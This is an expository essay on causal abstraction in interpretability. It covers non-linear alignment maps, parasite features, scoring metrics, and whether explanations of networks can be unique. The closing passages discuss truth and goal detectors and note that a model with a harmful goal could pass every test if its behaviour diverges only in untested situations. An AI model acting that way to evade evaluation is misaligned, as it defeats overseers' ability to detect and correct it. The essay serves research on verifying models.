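Geiger and colleagues mostly failed to find an algorithm when they looked for it in separate groups of a network's units, but they found it once they allowed a rotation of the activations. Rotation is a simple kind of recoding, and the definition of causal abstraction doesn't limit researchers to it. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if any reversible recoding is allowed, then under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task passes the intervention test on every network that performs the task. In their experiments, one algorithm passed perfectly even on untrained language models with random weights.

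### Three grades of alignment map

The alignment map turns a layer's activations into an equal number of new coordinates. Each of the algorithm's variables corresponds to some of these coordinates. In an interchange intervention, researchers copy the values of one variable's coordinates from the source input to the base input, then use the map's inverse to turn the result back into activations.

Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map. The identity map leaves the activations unchanged, so each coordinate is a single unit, and the test can succeed only if the network keeps different variables in different units. A linear map makes each new coordinate a weighted sum of the activations, so it can also pick out a variable that lies along a direction involving many units. The linear maps in these experiments were rotations, with or without a reflection.

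A non-linear map can follow any rule that has an inverse. The researchers used a small neural network whose design guarantees one. Each of its layers splits the numbers it receives into two halves, *u* and *v*, and computes

*u′* = *u* + *F*(*v*)

*v′* = *v* + *G*(*u′*)

We can recover *v* by subtracting *G*(*u′*) from *v′*, and then *u* by subtracting *F*(*v*) from *u′*, however complicated *F* and *G* are. Adding layers or enlarging *F* and *G* allows more complicated maps.

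### What the theorem assumes

According to the theorem, some alignment map gives an IIA of 100% for any algorithm and any network that meet these conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, which means that we could put them in a numbered list, even an endless one.
2. No layer loses any information about the input, so different inputs always produce different activations.
3. Every output is reachable from every layer, so for each output, some setting of the layer's activations makes the network produce it.
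4. The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Most of these assumptions are easy to accept for language models. Texts are countable, and large models have ample capacity. They have so many possible outputs that some might be unreachable in theory, but this seems rare in practice.

The assumption that no information is lost excludes more networks. In the two-unit network for the staircase light, when one switch is up, the activations are 1 and 0 regardless of which switch it is, so no map can use them to recover a step that depends on which switch is up. Sutter and colleagues proved that, with probability 1, transformers with random weights lose no information. Transformers are the kind of network behind most language models. The proof treats activations as exact real numbers. For the small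 trained network in their main experiment, they checked 1.28 million random inputs and found no two with the same activations.

### How the map can do the work

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. Since the inputs are countable, so are the activations they can produce in a layer. The map gives these activations new coordinates so that no two of them share a value on any coordinate. Each coordinate alone therefore identifies the whole input. Because the input determines the value of every variable, we can work out a variable's value from whichever coordinate we assign it to.

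A swap usually produces a combination of coordinates that no input produces. We can still determine the base input and the value the algorithm's variable should have from this combination, so we can calculate the algorithm's output. We then define the inverse map so that it sends the combination to activations that already lead the network to that output and that we haven't used for anything else.

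We never run out of such activations. At least one setting leads to the output we want, and a small enough change to it doesn't affect the output, so a whole region of settings leads to that output. The region contains uncountably many points, which is more than enough for the countably many combinations. Real computers round their numbers, so they have only finitely many settings and the proof doesn't strictly apply to them. The number is still enormous, since sixteen 32-bit units have 2⁵¹² possible settings.

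Suppose a different network for the staircase light has computed the answer by a certain layer. The layer's first unit is 1 if the lamp should be on and 0 if it should be off. Its second unit encodes the switch positions as 0 for neither up, 1 for only the bottom one, 2 for only the top one and 3 for both. The rest of the network turns on the lamp if the first unit is above 0.5, and ignores the second unit.

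Now take an algorithm that checks whether both switches are up, stores the answer, and then turns on the lamp if at least one switch is up and the stored answer is "no". The network doesn't perform that last step after this layer, because nothing is left to compute. To make the algorithm pass anyway, we map each of the four states to two new coordinates, both equal to its serial number. We assign the first coordinate to the stored answer, so that 3 means "yes" and any other number means "no".

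There are sixteen ways to choose a base and a source. In four of them, the two inputs are the same and the swap changes nothing. The other twelve produce pairs that never occur without a swap, so we can choose where the inverse map sends them. The table shows four of these twelve.

| Base | Source | Coordinates after the swap | Algorithm's output | Activations we choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both up | neither up | (0, 3) | on | (1, 4) |
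| only bottom up | both up | (3, 1) | off | (0, 5) |
| neither up | only top up | (2, 0) | off | (0, 6) |
| only top up | only bottom up | (1, 2) | on | (1, 7) |

Once we have dealt with all twelve in this way, the IIA is 100%, but that is because we ran the algorithm ourselves and wrote its answers into the map. We could make a different algorithm pass by changing the map's entries and leaving the network alone. Putnam grouped a rock's states to fit a sequence he had already chosen, and this map does much the same for the results of interventions. It gets around Chalmers's demand for separate parts because each new coordinate depends on the whole layer.

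### Do researchers find such maps in practice?

The theorem shows that a map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps on some pairs of inputs and measured the IIA on others. They began with the equality task, in which a network is given two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Their network had three internal layers of 16 units. With linear maps, the IIA for the algorithm that checks each pair separately fell sharply in the third layer, which seems to show where the network stores the intermediate results. With non-linear maps, the best of ten runs had a nearly perfect IIA in every layer, so the IIA no longer indicated where those results were stored.

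A related task gives stronger evidence, because the researchers knew which algorithm they had trained the network to use. The network receives three pairs of objects. If *p*, *q* and *r* stand for "the first pair matches", "the second pair matches" and "the third pair matches", the right answer is given by either of these formulas:

(*p* and *q*) or (*q* and *r*)

*q* and (*p* or *r*)

The two formulas always give the same output but have different intermediate steps. The researchers trained one network to hold the intermediate results of the longer formula in chosen units of its second layer. With identity and linear maps, the longer formula fitted that layer perfectly, and the shorter one reached an IIA of about 75%. When they trained another network on the shorter formula, the longer one reached about 65%. The simpler maps therefore correctly identified which formula each network was trained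 on. With non-linear maps, the gap between the formulas almost disappeared in the first network, and both formulas scored perfectly in the second.

The most complicated maps reached an IIA of over 80% on the equality task even with untrained networks, whose weights were still random. These networks should be harder to map, since they can't do the task and so don't satisfy the theorem's last assumption. The maps can still score well because the score covers only runs with a swap, and in all of those the inverse map can steer the network to the right answer. The map must therefore have learned much of the task itself.

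The researchers saw the same thing in Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes, on the task of continuing texts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm first checks whether the names repeat in their original order. If they do, it picks the name introduced second, and otherwise the one introduced first.

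The models had between 31 million and 410 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. With non-linear maps, the algorithm fitted untrained models of every size perfectly. It also fitted, though less accurately, the fully trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters, which never learn the task. These results go further than the theorem, which covers only networks that give the right answers on their own.

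In one of the untrained models, the map did not improve for about two thousand training steps, then improved suddenly. The search failed once on a model that had learned the task, which the researchers attributed to poor training of the map.

### An algorithm that didn't fit

One result seems to contradict the theorem. In the equality task, Sutter and colleagues also tested the rival algorithm that records the first object. Its IIA stayed near chance (50%) with all three grades of map.

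They concluded that the non-linear map was too small to do what the proof requires. When trained on the full set of 1.28 million examples, it couldn't get more than 55% right, even on those same examples. When they cut the training set to 1,000 examples, it got more than 99% of those right. Different inputs still produced different activations, so the network had kept the information, but it had pushed many of the activations very close together. Among pairs of inputs that gave the same results for both comparisons, the closest were about 0.085 apart before entering the network and 0.0003 apart in its third layer. For pairs that gave different results, the corresponding distances were 0.16 and 0.015. A map would need to be very finely tuned to treat such similar activations differently.

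This explanation is plausible, though a map that gets 1,000 examples right may only have memorised them. It also means that a failed search is still informative. If a map of a certain size can find one algorithm but not another, the first is easier to obtain from the network's activations, even if a large enough map could find both.

Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting, because building it takes perfect information about the activations and the network. The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn such a map from limited data, or that a learned map will work on new inputs. When they tested maps on names absent from the maps' training data, the algorithm still fitted a trained Pythia model but no longer fitted an untrained one.

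### Simpler maps become enough during training

The largest Pythia model in the study began to learn the task with the names after about 3,000 training steps. A non-linear map with eight layers gave a nearly perfect IIA before training began and throughout it. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect IIA only later. Linear maps came close to a perfect IIA only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in line with the model's performance. Small networks trained on the equality task followed a similar pattern.

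This suggests that the network takes over computation from the map during training. At first the map has to supply nearly all of it, and by the end a rotation is almost enough. If so, we learn more from finding the simplest map that succeeds than from knowing that some map does. Sutter and colleagues were inclined to take the pattern as support for linear coding, but said they couldn't turn this intuition into a formal argument. They also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on its own, so even linear maps may contribute part of the solution.

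### The non-linear representation dilemma

Researchers who use causal abstraction therefore have to choose between allowing only linear maps and allowing every map. If they allow only linear maps, they assume that networks code information along directions. When they fail to find a map, they can't tell whether the network doesn't use the algorithm or codes its variables in some other way. If they allow every map, finding one is no evidence that the network uses the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

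Researchers could allow maps of intermediate complexity, but there is no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. Researchers who use probes had the same problem some years earlier, because a sufficiently powerful probe can memorise the answers instead of finding them in the activations. They proposed several remedies, such as measuring how well a probe can memorise and reporting its accuracy alongside its complexity, but never agreed on one. The theorem shows that interventions alone don't avoid the problem, although many had hoped they would, since interventions test what a network uses as well as what its activations contain.

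How serious this problem is depends partly on how networks code information. As evidence against purely linear coding, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* cites research in which language models place the days of the week around a circle. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* treats such cases as linear features with more than one dimension. A circle lies in a plane, and a rotation can pick out the plane even though no single direction in it gives the day. In August 2025, the same paper reported no known case of a pretrained large language model that used a non-linear representation for one of an algorithm's variables, although small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols do code them non-linearly. This gives some support to the use of linear maps, but only limited support, because most studies have searched with linear maps and would probably have missed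 non-linear cases.

Cummins faced a version of the same choice when he asked for direct interpretations, in which the system itself does the computing. Our map for the staircase light isn't direct, since we wrote the algorithm's answers into it. But Cummins had no general limit on how much of the computing can be built into an interpretation, and the new results don't provide one either.

We can detect some cheating in a way Cummins couldn't, by comparing how well an algorithm fits a network before and after training. If it fits equally well, the fit can't be due to anything the network has learned. But cheating is also easier with an alignment map. Unlike misreading a calculator's display, which doesn't change what the calculator does, applying the map's inverse puts new activations into the network. It can use pathways in a way the network never would on its own.

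### Linear maps can cheat too

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that even linear maps, though restrictive, can make a network seem to use a property that it doesn't use. Suppose that inputs with and without some property lie far apart along one direction in a layer's activation space, and that pushing the activations along another direction changes the output. A linear map can combine the two directions, so that copying the property from one input to another also changes the output, even if the network never uses the property to decide that output. The researchers call the result a parasite feature.

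The staircase network that finished its work early is already an example. Call its first unit *u* and its serial number *n*. Instead of a map with twelve answers written into it, we can use a plain rotation:

*p* = (2*u* − *n*)/√5

*q* = (*u* + 2*n*)/√5

If we copy *p* from the source, keep *q* from the base, and rotate back, the first unit takes the values in this table. The lamp is on when the value is above 0.5.

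| Base | Source: neither up | Source: only bottom up | Source: only top up | Source: both up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither up | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | −1.2 |
| only bottom up | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| only top up | 1 | 1.4 | 1 | −0.2 |
| both up | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0 |

All sixteen results match the algorithm, so the IIA is again 100%. The rest of the network doesn't use the serial number, but the rotation uses it to change the first unit's value. This also weakens the inference from simple maps to genuine algorithms, because a network might pass with a rotation just because it stores both the answer and a record of the input.

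*Parasite Features* proves that an invertible linear map of this kind exists whenever some direction separates the inputs, some direction controls the output, and the groups are far enough apart relative to the spread within them. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

The researchers then looked for parasite features in real models. They invented a rule that gives masculine subjects a singular verb and feminine subjects a plural one, so that "The man next to the counter" continues with "is" and "The woman next to the counter" with "are". No competent model of English follows this rule. Rotations alone had some effect on Pythia's choice of verb, but a map that also applied a linear change to just two of the rotated coordinates had a much stronger effect. With this map, swapping the subject's gender changed whether the model preferred a singular or plural verb.

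No one would believe that rule, but researchers had taken the paper's other case seriously. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of such sums right, and an earlier benchmark had suggested that it might store whether to carry. Rotations couldn't find this variable, but the slightly richer map could. Copying the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 changed the answer from 91 to 81, as it should without the carry.

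However, when they removed the two coordinates, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random coordinates had no effect on average. The direction that separated sums with and without a carry was at right angles to the one that changed the answer. For subject-verb agreement, which the model really performs, the corresponding directions weren't at right angles. The researchers could also use the difference between the two kinds of sum to change answers by amounts other than ten, changes that have nothing to do with carrying.

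This is good evidence that the map, not the model, connected the carry to the answer. It isn't conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for a part that researchers remove. It also doesn't rule out that Llama stores the carry non-linearly. The researchers advise using richer maps when simple ones fail, but checking each apparent success for parasites.

### Proposals for restricting and scoring maps

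One response is to work out which recodings are harmless. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) start from a network in which each of an algorithm's variables already has its own block of coordinates. They proved that we can safely recode each block in any invertible way and then rearrange the coordinates, as long as we keep track of which ones belong together. After any other recoding, at least one of the algorithms that could fit those blocks no longer does, though a particular one may still fit.

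Their example of a harmful recoding also applies to the two light switches. Suppose we keep the position of the top switch but replace the position of the bottom one with whether the two switches differ. No information is lost. But to put the bottom switch down, we now have to set "differ" to "yes" if the top switch is up and to "no" if it is down. An intervention that used to fix one value now depends on the position of the top switch. Researchers can use the result to determine what they may change once they have the right blocks, but not to check whether the blocks are right, which is what the 2025 theorem puts in doubt.

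IIA compares only the final outputs, so an explanation can get a perfect IIA and still be wrong about the steps in between. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) tested more than thirty ways of scoring explanations, using ten simulated systems with generally accepted explanations and deliberately wrong versions of those explanations. The only scores that reliably distinguished the accepted explanations from the wrong ones used interventions and also tested the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out. The researchers' own measure, the Causal Abstraction Error, passed every test, and its value could stabilize after as few as 30 interventions.

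Testing the parts of the network that a mapping leaves out would expose a problem with the map in the 2025 proof, because its unassigned coordinates also carry the whole input and can affect the output. But Méloux and colleagues wrote the mappings for their ten systems by hand, so their results show only which scores can detect a bad explanation under a given mapping. A powerful search might still find a map that scores well for the wrong reasons, as happened with IIA.

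Another proposal is to take the limits from a theory of the subject matter. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that the search for maps in language models is currently "essentially unconstrained", and that linguistics could supply explicit constraints that experiments might refute. For example, a linguist would have rejected a rule linking a subject's gender to the number of its verb before anyone trained a map. But a model might process language in ways that no linguist has thought of, and a constraint based on linguistics could then exclude the correct map. Newman thought that Russell could escape triviality only by specifying a relation in advance, which requires knowing more than structure. Researchers who restrict alignment maps similarly have to assume something about how the network codes information before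 they can use interventions to find out which algorithm it runs.

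## Whether non-uniqueness defeats the search for a network's real representations

Restricting alignment maps does not guarantee a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues found 159 perfect mappings in one small XOR network without recoding its activations. Some researchers conclude that a unique explanation is unnecessary. Others have proposed further requirements that might single one out, or at least exclude explanations that an observer has merely read into the network.

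### Explanations that predict and control

On a pragmatic view, an explanation of a network is good enough if it lets us predict what the network will do, control it, or make decisions about it. Several explanations can meet that standard. Méloux and colleagues suggest that people demand just one partly because they prefer a single coherent story and want a definite conclusion.

They compare the situation to classical mechanics, which has two standard formulations, named after Joseph-Louis Lagrange and William Rowan Hamilton. Take a weight of mass *m* on a spring of stiffness *k*, at a distance *x* from its resting point. The Lagrangian formulation describes the weight by its position and its velocity *v*, and derives its motion from the quantity

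½*mv*² − ½*kx*²

The result is that mass times acceleration equals −*kx*. The Hamiltonian formulation uses position and momentum *p*, and starts from the total energy:

*p*²/2*m* + ½*kx*²

From this it derives two equations, *v* = *p*/*m* and d*p*/d*t* = −*kx*. Substituting *mv* for *p* in the second gives the Lagrangian result again. No observation of the weight could favour either formulation, and physicists use whichever is easier. Méloux and colleagues interpret the two as positing different underlying entities. One could also say that both formulations describe the same entities, because *p* = *mv* translates one into the other.

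The comparison works for explanations that agree in all circumstances, but explanations of networks may agree only on the tested inputs. Suppose a network says which of two prices is higher, and every price in the tests is between 1.00 and 9.99. It might compare the prices as numbers, or it might compare them character by character, as a dictionary orders words. Both explanations correctly predict every answer in the tests, but they disagree about 10.00 and 9.50. The first predicts that the network will say 10.00 is higher, while the second predicts 9.50, because "1" comes before "9" in dictionary order.

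*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that explanations that fit the data equally well can diverge arbitrarily on unseen data. A pragmatist who will only use prices below ten can ignore the difference, but anyone else needs to know which explanation is right and can find out by testing.

Control also covers several things that don't always go together. In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues objected that some interventions on networks work by activating pathways that are dormant in normal use, so the resulting explanations misdescribe the network. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that the explanations still let people predict and manipulate the network. Méloux and colleagues think the dispute is resolved once each side says what it wants an explanation for.

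In Llama's addition, though, researchers could change the model's answers using the two coordinates that seemed to store the carry, yet removing those coordinates did almost no harm. Saying that they store the carry is a good explanation for someone who only wants to change answers, but someone who relied on it to repair a model that carries badly would be working on the wrong part. Once we have said what we will use an explanation for, the pragmatic view lets us decide which of the remaining differences to ignore, but it doesn't narrow down the content, the algorithm or its location.

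### The child and the arrows

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* makes the larger concession that if we allow every mapping, a network implements every algorithm covered by the 2025 theorem. It counts even the contrived cases as implementation, because we can use the mapping to control the network. But it argues that some true claims of this kind explain little, because we almost always want to know more than how one system handled a fixed list of inputs, such as what it will do with inputs we haven't tried, or after further training, often on a task that nobody has defined exactly.

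Its example is a child who always succeeds at the equality task when the first pair consists of shapes and the second of faces. We might guess that the child uses the obvious algorithm, which compares the shapes, compares the faces, and then compares the results. If this is right, and the child can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the child should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. If the child fails, the state we took to represent sameness represents at best sameness of faces.

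A second child might have memorised the answers. With two kinds of shape and two kinds of face, there are only 2⁴ = 16 possible displays, and both children give the same answers to all of them. A network that had memorised the answers could even pass the intervention test for the first child's algorithm, given a sufficiently elaborate mapping. Replacing the faces with arrows creates 16 new displays. The first child can still use the same method, but the second has to guess.

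The paper also describes a circuit between these extremes. It stores whether the first pair matches, but works out the final answer directly from all four items, with no separate result for the second pair. We can still calculate that result, because the second pair matches exactly when the first result and the final answer are both "yes" or both "no", so an invertible recoding turns this circuit into the usual algorithm. But to set the first pair's result to "different" and leave the second pair's alone, we have to change the stored result and also replace the rule for the final answer with one that gives the opposite of whether the second pair matches. Knowing that the algorithm fits under this recoding gives us little reason to expect success with arrows, because the circuit has no comparison of the second pair that could take arrows in place of faces.

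This reply is harder to accept because we can't rely on contrived mappings being difficult to find in practice. Sutter and colleagues learned maps that fitted some algorithms even to untrained networks. *How Causal Abstraction* reports that they found it "strikingly difficult" to identify the interventions, and couldn't learn them even with reversible networks of several layers, but that result concerns a different algorithm, the one that records the first object.

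A different result from the same experiments supports the appeal to generalisation. The maps still worked on new names for a trained model but not for an untrained one. This test, which applies the arrows test to a mapping, distinguished a fit that depended on what the model had learned from one that the map had supplied. A mapping that passes may still fail on other kinds of input, just as a child who can deal with arrows might fail with musical notes.

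Generalisation can therefore help narrow down which algorithm a network implements and where in the network it is implemented. It can also help narrow down what the states represent, for example by separating "these faces match" from "these things match". But *How Causal Abstraction* assumes that the inputs and outputs already have contents, and asks only what the states between them represent.

### Why prediction can't choose between isomorphic contents

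Without that assumption, there are contents that no amount of generalisation can separate. To predict what a network will do with an input *x*, we interpret *x*, run the algorithm *A* on the result, and translate the algorithm's output back into a state of the network. If *I* is the interpretation, the prediction is

*I*⁻¹(*A*(*I*(*x*)))

(If several physical states have the same interpretation, this gives the group of states rather than one of them.) Now relabel everything with a one-to-one mapping *h*, as in the proof that a machine simulates many functions. The new algorithm undoes *h*, runs *A*, and applies *h* again, so its prediction is

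*I*⁻¹(*h*⁻¹(*h*(*A*(*h*⁻¹(*h*(*I*(*x*)))))))

Each *h* cancels with the *h*⁻¹ next to it, so the prediction doesn't change. This holds whether or not anyone has tried *x*. If we relabel the algorithm's internal values as well, the same reasoning applies to interventions.

Suppose we have tested the five-state device on every combination except *s*₃ with *s*₃. If it adds modulo 5, then 3 + 3 is 1, so it should go to *s*₁. If it multiplies modulo 11, then *s*₃ stands for 5, and 5 × 5 is 3, which is also *s*₁. Both readings make the same prediction, so the result will show that both are right or both are wrong about this case.

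The arrows could separate "these faces match" from "these things match" because those contents led to different predictions, but isomorphic contents always lead to the same predictions. Cummins thought the extra contents were harmless because an explanation needs only one of them. They are also not a problem for someone who agrees with Egan that content is an informal gloss. They are a problem for anyone who expects enough successful prediction to reveal what a state is really about.

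### States that belong to the system

In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, Ma and Kanai (2026) ask which computations a system performs regardless of how an observer chooses to describe it. They ask because they think consciousness can't depend on such a choice, but the question also matters for representation.

They discuss an example from a critic of computational theories, in which the same sequence of voltages can be read as Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, as the same music upside down and backwards, or as stock prices. They agree that nothing in the voltages favours any of these readings. In their view, though, choosing a label is different from choosing which variables to study and how to intervene on them. Changing a label leaves every prediction unchanged, so only the choice of variables can be wrong about the system, by leading to predictions of effects that don't occur.

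In their companion paper on simulated consciousness, Kanai and Ma show how much this requirement can exclude. They describe a machine that stores two values, *x* and *y*, and takes an input *u*, each 0 or 1. At every step, the new *x* is the old *y*, and the new *y* is 1 if exactly one of the old *x* and *u* is 1. The output is *x*. If *x* and *y* start at 0 and the inputs are 1, 0, 0, 0, the outputs are 0, 0, 1, 0, 1.

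We could build this machine as a loop, with one register for *x* and one for *y*. We could also build it as a chain with a new pair of parts for each step, or as a table that lists the output for every history of inputs. All three give the same outputs, as long as the chain doesn't run out of parts. To hold *y* at 0 throughout, which should make every output 0, we hold one register in the loop but a different part at each step in the chain, and the table has no part we could hold. The three machines therefore differ in internal organisation, although no test of their outputs would show it.

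The requirement also excludes the contrived maps for the staircase light, which added a variable for "both switches are up" to a layer that already held the answer. The answer is "off" whether both switches are up or neither is, so nothing after that layer responds to the difference. By Kanai and Ma's standard, the distinction therefore isn't the network's own. Both the map with twelve invented entries and the plain rotation fail the requirement, although each had an IIA of 100%.

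This requirement therefore narrows down the algorithm and its location more than IIA alone does, but it doesn't guarantee a single candidate for either. Kanai and Ma allow a system's units to be mixtures of physical elements, and leave open which set of mixtures is the system's own. Choosing that set is much the same problem as choosing an alignment map. They also allow a system to have the relevant kind of organisation at more than one level of detail.

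Ma and Kanai test whether a property belongs to a system by checking whether it survives relabelling, so differences between isomorphic contents fail by definition. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) rejects their view of consciousness and ties consciousness to the metabolism of living things, but it agrees that a system's causal organisation doesn't depend on an observer. Ma and Kanai don't rule out that relations to the environment also help to determine what a system computes. A theory like Shea's could supply such relations, but it would have to add them to the internal organisation.

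### The dead salmon

In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis tested many regions of its brain without correcting for the number of tests, and found some that seemed to respond. If each of 1,000 tests has a 5% chance of a false positive, we should expect about 50 false positives.

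*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a similar result for BERT with random weights, which had learned nothing. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some patterns of activation correlated with whether the review was favourable, and a simple probe did better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests would remove the correlations, but some other false findings are large enough to survive this correction. Detecting those requires comparing the trained network with randomised versions of it. Twenty can be enough, because a trained network that was no different from them would have only a 1 in 21 chance of scoring highest, which is just under 5%.

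The paper distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail:

| Failure | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on chance or on small choices of method | An autoencoder finds different features after a different random start |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly | Researchers allow only linear maps, but the network codes the variable non-linearly |
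| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | Two algorithms both have an IIA of 100% |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | Researchers measure one thing and make a claim about another | A probe can read a concept, so researchers say that the network computes it |

Larger samples and repeated runs reduce estimation error, and comparisons with randomised networks detect many mismatches. Neither solves non-identifiability, because a better estimate of how well two explanations fit can't distinguish between them if they fit equally well.

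The paper therefore recommends that researchers state which questions an explanation should answer, which explanations they will consider, and how they will measure errors. If several explanations do equally well, researchers should report all of them. IIA fits this scheme, since each swap can be treated as a question about what the network would do. Asking fewer questions can't produce a unique explanation, because any explanation that answers a whole list perfectly also answers every part of it. Asking more can help, especially if several parts of a network could each do the same job. When researchers disable one such part, another may take over, so they need to intervene on the parts in combination.

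This discipline can narrow down the algorithm and its location, and it shows how much ambiguity remains. It is compatible with the idea that a network really runs one algorithm, but according to the paper, a realist who wants to find that algorithm needs evidence that singles it out. Simplicity won't always be enough, because a simplicity preference that treats mirror images alike can't choose between two explanations that are mirror images of each other.

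The paper allows an explanation to count as unique even if others differ from it by a symmetry that researchers have agreed to ignore, such as a rotation of the activations. Isomorphic contents differ in a similar way, because relabelling one as another doesn't change the answer to any question about the network's activations or outputs. If researchers agree to ignore relabelling, they can have a unique explanation, but it won't specify a content. Otherwise they will never have a unique explanation.

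### Matching the network at every layer

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, are more optimistic. They argue that a network that generalises to new cases contains an ideal explanation of its own behaviour, its "ur-explanation". A researcher's explanation is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's activations at each layer. This is stricter than behavioural faithfulness, which requires only the same outputs.

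The standard can decide between algorithms. If we describe the two-unit network for the staircase light as counting the raised switches, we can predict all three values of unit *a*, whereas if we describe it as checking whether at least one switch is up, we can predict only whether *a* is zero. The first description is more faithful, and it also specifies where the count is.

However, a complete record of the network's calculations is more faithful still. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recognise that every network has this "straightforward explanation", but don't consider it a good one because it is neither short nor illuminating. A good explanation has to leave things out, and they accept that what it should leave out depends on people's existing concepts and goals. For instance, someone who wants a guarantee about a safety-critical system needs more precision than someone who wants to steer a model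 roughly in one direction. Two explanations could then be equally good for different purposes without either being the ur-explanation.

The definition also leaves unclear what it means for an algorithm's values to match activations. "The first pair matches" is either true or false, while a layer's activations are a list of numbers. Comparing them requires a mapping, and the definition doesn't specify which mappings are allowed. If any mapping is allowed, we face the non-linear representation dilemma again.

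To show that there is a unique ur-explanation, Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt the argument, made famous by Hilary Putnam, that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories weren't at least approximately true. They first argue that a network's success would be a miracle if its internal states didn't correspond to things in the world. They then argue that if an explanation of a network predicts the activations at every layer, and those activations pass Harding's tests for representation, the explanation could be far from the ur-explanation only by a remarkable coincidence.

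Success is a good reason to take an explanation seriously, particularly if it extends to cases that nobody used to construct the explanation. But success is strong evidence of truth only if false explanations would probably have failed. In the XOR networks, incompatible explanations all passed the same test, so they can't all have passed because they were true. Predicting the activations at every layer is a harder test and might eliminate some of them, but it couldn't eliminate a relabelled version of the best explanation, which makes the same predictions. At most, success supports whatever the successful explanations have in common.

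### Claims that a model represents truth or a goal

Some of the claims people most want to make about AI models are about content. *How Causal Abstraction* mentions 2024 work by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who looked for truth along directions in language models' activations. Suppose researchers find a direction that separates true statements from false ones, and does so much better in the trained model than in randomised versions. Suppose also that moving the activations along this direction changes whether the model agrees with a statement, and that the same direction works for new topics. This would be good evidence that the model uses a state that usually goes with truth.

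The state might still stand for what most people believe. Researchers could test this with popular misconceptions. If the state groups them with the false statements, it isn't simply tracking popularity. If it groups them with the true ones, it may stand for popular belief, or it may stand for truth and the model shares the misconceptions. Deciding between these two interpretations requires more data and a standard for what counts as an error.

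It is harder to separate truth from what well-informed people would believe, because we would need statements that we know well-informed people are wrong about. We have no such examples for questions that nobody can yet answer, and those are the questions for which a truth detector would be most useful.

Testing cannot rule out another alternative reading, but this one is harmless. Suppose we reverse the meanings, so that the state we took to mean "true" means "false" and vice versa. Where the model seemed to compute "and", it would then compute "or". On this reading, the model internally misjudges nearly every statement and corrects for this when it answers. Both readings predict the same activations and answers. A theory of content might reject the reversed reading, for instance because the state's connection with true statements explains why training preserved it. But a detector built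 on either reading would flag the same cases.

A similar problem arises for goals. Suppose engineers train a robot to leave buildings in which the exit is always a green door. They find an internal state that seems to specify where the robot is heading. When they change it, the robot heads for a different place, from any starting point and around any obstacle. This is good evidence that the state works as a goal, because working as a goal is a causal role, which interventions can test for. But the goal might be to reach the exit or to reach a green door. In these buildings, both descriptions predict the robot's behaviour perfectly and let the engineers control it. They predict different behaviour only in a building where the exit isn't the green door, such as one with a red exit door and a green cupboard door.

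If a penalty is just a score with its sign reversed, a model that aims for a low penalty will do the same thing in every situation as one that aims for a high score. Someone who wants to show that a model has no harmful goal can ignore alternatives of this kind, but needs to test situations in which a harmful goal and a harmless one would lead to different behaviour. If the behaviour would differ only in situations that developers can't reproduce or haven't thought of, a model with the harmful goal could pass every test they run.
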